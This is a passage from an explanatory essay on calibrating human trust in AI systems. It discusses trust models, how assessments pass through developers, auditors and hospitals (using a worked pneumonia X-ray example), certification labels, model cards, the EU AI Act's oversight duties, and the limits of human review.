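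On the fifth question, where the assistant was always wrong, conversation persuaded students more often than hints did (42% against 17% overall). Conversation did give students some information about accuracy on the earlier questions, where those who weren't told the answers came round to the assistant's view more often when it was right (81%) than when it was wrong (48%). Hints produced no such difference. But students didn't seem to learn from their own disagreements that the assistant was unreliable, since a bad record made no significant difference on the fifth question.

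In another experiment, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). Some may have assumed that machines are more reliable, which is one of the heuristics in MATCH. But the AI may also have given better arguments, so the result doesn't show that people used this heuristic.

Much of the evidence is hard to interpret because researchers can account for either result afterwards. If an explanation increases trust, they can attribute the increase to a heuristic, and if it doesn't, they can say that people processed the explanation carefully. A stronger test would predict the result in advance and vary two conditions at once. For example, a study could vary how prominent a confidence figure is and whether the figure tracks mistakes or is random. Making the figure more prominent should help people judge answers only if it tracks mistakes.

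### Can anyone measure actual trustworthiness?

If a system's actual trustworthiness depends on personal standards, researchers can't measure it by testing the system alone. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) avoids this problem by treating trustworthiness as a property of the system. Even then, nobody can observe it directly, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field.

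Under Schlicker and colleagues' definition, a system also becomes more trustworthy for someone who lowers her standards, an odd consequence that they accept. This could make the model hard to disprove. If a person trusts a chatbot that is often wrong, a researcher could say either that she judged it badly or that she judged it well by low standards.

Schlicker and colleagues reply that people's standards for trustworthiness aren't arbitrary. They expect these standards to overlap because people share a general idea of what makes a system trustworthy, though the mix and weighting may differ from person to person. They concede that people may be unable to state their standards or identify the cues they used, and they call for research to make the concepts measurable.

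The reply is reasonable, but overlap alone doesn't show whether a particular person has judged a system correctly. Researchers would need to record her standards before she sees the system. In the skin-cancer example, they could ask what accuracy she requires on skin like hers, measure the classifier's accuracy on such skin, and check whether she judges correctly if it meets her standard.

This would be harder for a standard such as fairness. Schlicker and colleagues describe two people who both want a fair system, but one means that it should treat everyone equally and the other that people who contribute more should receive more. A researcher would have to ask what each person meant by "fair" to learn that their standards differ.

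## How trust passes through organisations, certification and law

People often have no chance to judge an AI system themselves. A patient who has a chest X-ray may never learn that the hospital uses software to help read it. Someone else chose that software, and the patient depends on a series of people who checked it.

### One person's judgement becomes another's cue

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model also has a social level, which describes how judgements spread. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish *primary cues*, which come directly from the system, from *secondary cues*, which come from someone else's assessment of it. If a developer tests a tool and sends the result to an auditor, the result is a primary cue for her and a secondary cue for him.

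Each person in the network uses the available cues to judge the tool and creates new cues for others. Developers write documentation, auditors issue certificates, and a chief executive gives a speech in favour of the tool. Cues can also travel back to developers. If a doctor reports a fault, the developer may lose some confidence in the tool and fix it.

Secondary cues spare people work they often couldn't do themselves, such as a patient testing a hospital's software. But these cues can mislead. Some are deceptive, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and others are honest mistakes, as when a colleague praises a tool she hardly knows. Cues can also be incomplete. In one of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, a certifier learns only a system's accuracy because the designer saw no need to provide other measures. If 80 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a tool that calls every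 scan clear is 92% accurate but misses every case.

Secondary cues also reflect the standards of whoever produced them. A hospital manager may approve a tool because it cuts costs, while a doctor who hears that it is "approved" assumes it rarely misses a diagnosis.

### From developer to patient

Suppose a company develops a tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In the company's test, the tool gets 920 of 1,000 scans right. By mistake, 300 of the scans come from patients whose other scans were in the training data. The tool is right on 99% of those 300 and on 89% of the other 700, so its accuracy on new patients is 89%, not 92%.

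The developers also worry about scans from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand. Only 60 of the scans came from these machines, and the tool got 47 of them right (78%). With so few scans, the true accuracy could easily be below 70% or above 85%. The table shows what might happen next.

| Who | What they go on | What they pass on | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
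| Developer | The test | "92% accurate, but 78% on 60 portable scans" | The overlap with the training data, which nobody noticed |
| Auditor | The developer's report | A certificate, with the portable figure in an appendix | The fact that the auditor didn't repeat the test |
| Purchaser | The certificate and a summary | "Certified and 92% accurate" | The portable figure |
| Doctor | The hospital's email and the tool's result | "Your scan is clear" | Any mention of the tool |
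| Patient | The doctor's word | "They checked me thoroughly" | Any remaining doubt |

If the hospital requires an accuracy of at least 90%, the early error leads it to buy a tool that it would have rejected had it known the true figure. This can happen even if everyone after the developer acts honestly.

The doubt about portable scans disappears because everyone shortens the message, and a caveat is the easiest part to cut. If the doctor works on a ward where most patients need portable scans, she doesn't get the figure she most needs.

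The doctor may also be more confident than she should be because she seems to have several endorsements: the company's test, the certificate, the hospital's approval and her colleagues' satisfaction. Suppose she starts with even odds that the tool is good enough, and each endorsement is three times as likely for a good tool as for a bad one. Four independent endorsements would raise her estimate to about 99% (odds of 81 to 1). If all four rest on the same test, her estimate should rise to only 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

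An auditor who tested the tool on 1,000 new scans would probably find about 890 correct answers instead of 920, a difference too large to explain by chance. Catching the error then would be much easier than correcting the figure after every hospital that bought the tool has repeated it.

The doctor also has to judge single outputs, which nobody earlier in the chain has to do. Schlicker and colleagues point out that end users must decide, for example, whether a recommendation is one of the 5% that, according to the documentation, will be wrong. A certificate can't help her decide this. A confidence figure might, but if the developers calibrated it on the same 1,000 scans, it will probably be too high as well.

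### Trust in technologies and trust in rules

Other socio-technical accounts differ on what people should trust. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) starts with the qualities of ability, benevolence and integrity, and adds predictability. It then sorts the technologies that could support these qualities into four groups: fairness, explainability, auditability and safety.

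They also propose a "Chain of Trust" that links the stages of machine learning, from collecting data to presenting the output. The chain helps people find where a problem arose. In the X-ray example, the problem was in the data, so a log of which patients were in the training set, a form of auditability, would have revealed it, while an explanation that highlighted part of a lung would not.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, don't reject this model, but argue that it shouldn't be applied to the general public. In their view, it breaks down for the public at each of three steps:

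- *Belief*: people lack the expertise to assess an AI system, and they meet too many systems to monitor them all, often without knowing it.
- *Decision*: people can't decide to accept a risk they don't understand. Whether AI is good for society is also a different kind of question from whether to rely on a colleague.
- *Action*: people often can't refuse. A loan applicant doesn't choose whether the bank uses AI, so she can't punish a bad system by avoiding it.

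Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust only "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the means of enforcing them, not the companies that make or use it. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who described institutions in terms of symbols, norms and power. A doctor's white coat is a symbol, for example, but it reassures patients only because they believe that someone will stop doctors who break the rules. By the same reasoning, an AI certificate gives the public little reason for trust if no company ever loses one.

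Knowles and Richards therefore want documentation that outside auditors can check, since most patients will never read a technical report on an X-ray tool. They also want visible penalties when a system fails.

It is debatable whether confidence counts as trust when it depends on regulation to restrain the other party. Toreini and colleagues cite a scale that classes it as a form of distrust. Someone who boards a plane because inspectors check it may have little faith in the airline. But for the public, whether the inspections work seems more important than whether this confidence is called trust.

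Knowles and Richards's argument is theoretical. Visible enforcement could have mixed effects, because news of a fine shows both that regulators are working and that a company broke the rules. Their account is also more useful to the public than to the doctor, who still has to decide about the scan in front of her.

### Learning from colleagues' decisions

Ehsan and colleagues (2021) proposed *social transparency*, a remedy closer to the individual decision. Users would see an AI's past recommendations, along with who received each one, what they did with it, when and why. Ideally, they would also see what happened afterwards.

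In the hospital, the tool could show a note beside its result: "Two doctors overruled 'clear' on portable scans this month. Both patients had pneumonia." This would tell the doctor about the uncertainty that the purchaser's summary left out, at the point when she needed to know.

However, seeing colleagues' decisions can spread mistakes. If the first two doctors accept a result because they are busy, a third may take this as evidence and accept it too. A fourth then sees three acceptances, although nobody has looked closely at the scan. Showing outcomes alongside decisions reduces this risk, because an acceptance that turned out badly warns later doctors. Doctors may also overrule the tool less often if a manager can see their names.

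Ehsan and colleagues explored the idea by interviewing 29 AI users and practitioners about an imagined scenario. The interviews can suggest what people would find useful, but not whether they would make better decisions.

### A scorecard for organisations

Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* assesses a system together with the organisation that uses it. The scorecard combines three criteria from Mayer's earlier work (ability, benevolence and integrity) with four from the US National Science Foundation, which did not define them. They take fairness to mean that good outcomes are spread evenly across groups, and ethics to mean that decisions favour those who deserve it. The table paraphrases their questions for a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages.

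| | Fairness | Ethics | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Does it have the data to treat groups equitably? | Can it allow for an applicant's circumstances? | Does it collect what the bank needs to justify decisions to a regulator? | Are its criteria clear to applicants? |
| Benevolence | Do its programmers want it to serve people like me better? | Does its design allow for good reasons behind a missed payment? | Does someone correct the problems that come to light? | Does it help applicants to succeed next time? |
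| Integrity | Are its fairness figures honest? | Does it avoid using optional information against applicants? | Are its justifications true? | Are its disclosures complete? |

The questions can separate qualities that people might otherwise confuse. If the bank's AI favours married applicants, a married couple who oppose such discrimination could rate it high on benevolence, because it serves people like them, but low on integrity.

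Singh and Mayer suggest adding up the answers across rows or columns, which could hide a serious failure. If each answer scores from 0 to 2, a tool with full marks on three of the four ability questions would score 6 out of 8, even if it got a zero on the fourth for lacking the data to treat some groups equitably. An applicant from one of those groups would be right to care more about the zero than the total. The scorecard seems more useful as a list of questions than as a source of scores.

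### When distrust is reasonable

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) disputes the idea, compatible with all these approaches, that better evidence would remove distrust. It argues that trust is a moral relationship between people, in which the person who trusts accepts vulnerability and expects honesty, commitment and respect in return. The people who build, sell and use an AI system can owe others these things, although the system itself can't.

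On this view, people can have good reason to distrust a system that complies with every rule. Amugongo and colleagues point to experiences of surveillance, discrimination and exclusion. Suppose a hospital once passed patients' records to the police. A patient who remembers this might refuse to use the hospital's symptom checker even if she believes its answers are accurate. A higher accuracy figure doesn't address her distrust, because it comes from what the hospital did.

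Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relationships with others. They recommend long-term work with communities throughout a system's development. They also cite the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who describes how opaque AI in a clinic can create gaps in the exchange of information between the AI, the clinician and the patient, in responsibility for mistakes, and in the patient's ability to make an informed decision. Explaining the output is necessary but not enough to close these gaps. Developers should also document whom they consulted and how they took those people's values into account.

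People may refuse an AI system for reasons other than its accuracy, which is a serious challenge to calibration as a goal. If a patient refuses a symptom checker because of what might happen to her records, researchers would count her choice as under-reliance, even though she may have judged its accuracy correctly. A company could then treat her reasonable objection as a problem to solve with a better display.

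Even users who have a good relationship with a developer need to know when an output is wrong. A respectful developer who consults patients for years can still produce a tool that recommends the wrong dose, and people who trust the developer might even check its output less.

The two positions are mostly compatible because they concern different decisions. Calibration is a reasonable goal when someone has agreed to use a system and is deciding whether to follow an output, but it is the wrong standard for deciding whether they should have to use the system. The relationship can also help with calibration, since patients may know about problems that developers didn't think to test, such as a symptom checker that misunderstands a local word for pain. But *Beyond Abstract Compliance* illustrates its principles with cases from healthcare and education, which isn't evidence that following them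 leads to better-calibrated trust.

### What certification labels do

Certification labels are the simplest way to pass on an assessment. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* and surveyed another 302, in a sample that matched the Swiss census. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels seemed to ease worries about data, such as privacy, more than worries about model performance.

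Later results are less encouraging. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, though they did increase trust among people who trusted the issuing institution. This fits the idea that a secondary cue depends on its source. Participants most wanted the system to be verified, but they understood verification seals the least.

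One possible explanation for the weak effect, described in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels work best when people find a system moderately trustworthy and make little difference when they already find it very trustworthy or very untrustworthy. This could reconcile the two results, but to test it, researchers would have to vary how trustworthy the system seems.

A label might also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification initially raised trust and reduced vigilance, but these effects diminished once people had used the system. OwnYourAI sells AI services, and its summary is weak evidence. If the finding is right, labels most influence people with the least experience, including patients who use a tool only once.

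None of these results shows that labels improve calibration. Labels can do that only if certified systems are better than uncertified ones. Suppose 80% of tools on the market are good, and every company applies for a certificate. If auditors pass 95% of good tools and 40% of bad ones, about 90% of certified tools are good, only 10 percentage points more than in the whole market. Only 25% of the tools that fail are good, so a missing label is stronger evidence here than a label. If companies certify themselves and all of them pass, the label doesn't help buyers distinguish good tools from bad ones.

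Schlicker and colleagues recommend that a "trustworthy AI" label come with a summary of the standards behind it, because people may otherwise assume the label covers whatever they care about. For example, the doctor would learn more from "tested on 60 portable scans" than from a seal.

### Trust in government among chatbot users in China

People's views of institutions can also affect how they see a system that carries no label. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. All participants had recently used at least one Chinese AI product and one foreign one, and they rated DeepSeek (Chinese) and ChatGPT (American) on five-point scales.

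Huang and colleagues measured *cognitive trust* (concerning competence and reliability) and *affective trust* (concerning emotional connection and perceived care). They also asked about trust in the government, including its policies on AI. The table shows the average ratings at low and high levels of institutional trust (one standard deviation below and above the mean).

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
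|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective trust, low institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective trust, high institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

People who trusted the government more also gave ChatGPT higher ratings. They may be more trusting in general, or more inclined to agree with survey statements. But that alone wouldn't explain why DeepSeek's lead was larger among them, especially for affective trust.

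Huang and colleagues suggest that people with high institutional trust see the limits on what a Chinese chatbot will discuss as protection rather than a flaw. That is possible, but none of the questions about the two chatbots mentioned such limits. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show that trust in government caused the difference. National pride could have raised both.

The sample was unusual too. Judging by the reported averages, roughly two-thirds of participants were students. People in mainland China generally need a workaround to reach ChatGPT, so those who distrust foreign AI most are unlikely to have taken part.

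The two groups were judging the same products, so if people's ratings of competence depend partly on their view of the government, some of them are probably misjudging how often the answers are right. The survey can't show which people, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure the chatbots' accuracy. It also doesn't show whether people followed the answers differently.

### Model cards and voluntary guidance

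Several formal instruments are meant to keep information from getting lost between organisations. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that state what a model is for, how its developers tested it, how well it performs for different groups and where it shouldn't be used. A good card for the X-ray tool would show its accuracy on portable scans next to its overall accuracy.

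A model card helps only if the developers include the relevant figures and later readers see them. Developers may leave figures out, as with the calibration results missing from the reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed. Readers also can't learn from a card about an error that the developers haven't noticed, such as the overlap between training and test patients, unless someone outside the company can check the underlying data.

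The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its recommendations include defining, assessing and documenting how people will oversee a system. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists over-reliance and automation bias among the risks. A hospital can use these documents to find useful questions for a supplier, but the documents don't oblige the supplier to answer.

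### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does create legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three articles bear directly on calibrated trust:

- *Article 13* requires instructions for the organisation that uses the system. They have to cover its purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
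- *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.
- *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a statement in the instructions of that level and how the developer measured it.

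These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The later date probably applies to many diagnostic tools.

In the hospital example, Article 13 would help get the portable figure from the developer to the hospital, but it wouldn't ensure that the hospital passed it on to patients. None of the three articles requires a confidence figure for each output, so a developer could comply by declaring a single overall accuracy, without a display to help the doctor see which scans have low confidence figures. These articles usually wouldn't cover a general chatbot, even if someone like Wilson asked it about a symptom.

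Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, a warning about the AI's limitations had inconsistent effects. Schlicker and colleagues argue that to oversee a system effectively, people need relevant cues to tell when to rely on it and when to reject its output. A reminder that the tool makes mistakes doesn't help people identify which scans it has misread.

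The Act relies on *conformity assessment*, a check that a system meets the legal requirements. Depending on the system, the developer or an outside body carries out the check. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, criticises the EU for presenting conformity as a mark of trustworthiness without ever defining trust. He also doubts that companies will be strict when they assess themselves. Users who rely on an assessment still have to decide whether to trust the assessor.

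### Who gains from more trust?

The company that sells the X-ray tool benefits whenever a hospital relies on it, at least until a mistake becomes public, but the patient benefits only when the output is right or the doctor catches the error. A campaign to "increase trust in AI" therefore helps the company more reliably than it helps the patient.

Governments have an interest in trust too. Bareis quotes the AI Act's stated purpose, which includes "promoting the uptake" of trustworthy AI. Knowles and Richards criticise the common assumption that distrust is merely a barrier to adoption. Wider adoption may well benefit patients if the tools are good, but people's willingness to use a tool isn't evidence that it's good.

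Bareis acknowledges that widespread distrust is harmful, because people may reject useful systems and doubt the government's ability to regulate. But he adds that distrust can work as a check by drawing attention to bad systems and empty promises. A certification scheme that removed people's doubts without improving the systems would also remove some of the pressure to improve them.

Those who define "trustworthy" strongly influence who benefits. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. The papers concentrated on technical qualities such as robustness and transparency, and paid less attention to social context. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that what counts as trustworthy depends on who has the power to define it. A company that chooses its own criteria will probably choose ones it already meets.

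### Checking without time or authority

Many organisations promise that a person will check the AI's output. The check works only if that person has time to find mistakes and the authority to act on them.

Suppose a doctor reviews 60 of the tool's results in a shift. At 89% accuracy, six or seven will be wrong. A proper check takes five minutes, so checking all 60 would take five hours. She has one hour, which is enough for 12. If she picks those 12 at random, she will catch one or two errors. If she instead checks the 12 results that a confidence display marks as least certain, and half of the errors are among them, she will catch about three. The display more than doubles the number of errors she catches, but she still misses half.

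A lack of authority can limit her just as much. She may need a senior doctor's approval to overrule the tool, or have to write a justification that she wouldn't need if she agreed with it. She may also expect to be blamed for a mistake if she overruled the tool, but not if she followed it. She might then follow a result she thinks is probably wrong. This would look like over-reliance, but her trust in the tool is low, and a better confidence figure wouldn't change her decision.

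Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time for a review, and "support" is open to wide interpretation. A hospital could assign a qualified doctor to oversee the system but give her only a minute to review each scan.

Time and authority aren't enough if she can't tell which outputs are wrong. The community health workers in the *Trade-offs* experiment were free to reject the chatbot's advice but often followed it when it was wrong.

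A hospital can use its own records to see whether the doctors' review of the tool could be working. If the tool is wrong on 11% of scans and doctors overrule it on 0.5%, they catch at most one error in 22. The hospital could also mix scans with known answers into the doctors' usual work, including some that the tool gets wrong, and count how many of those errors the doctors catch. If they catch very few, the hospital should give them more time or stop describing their review as a safeguard.
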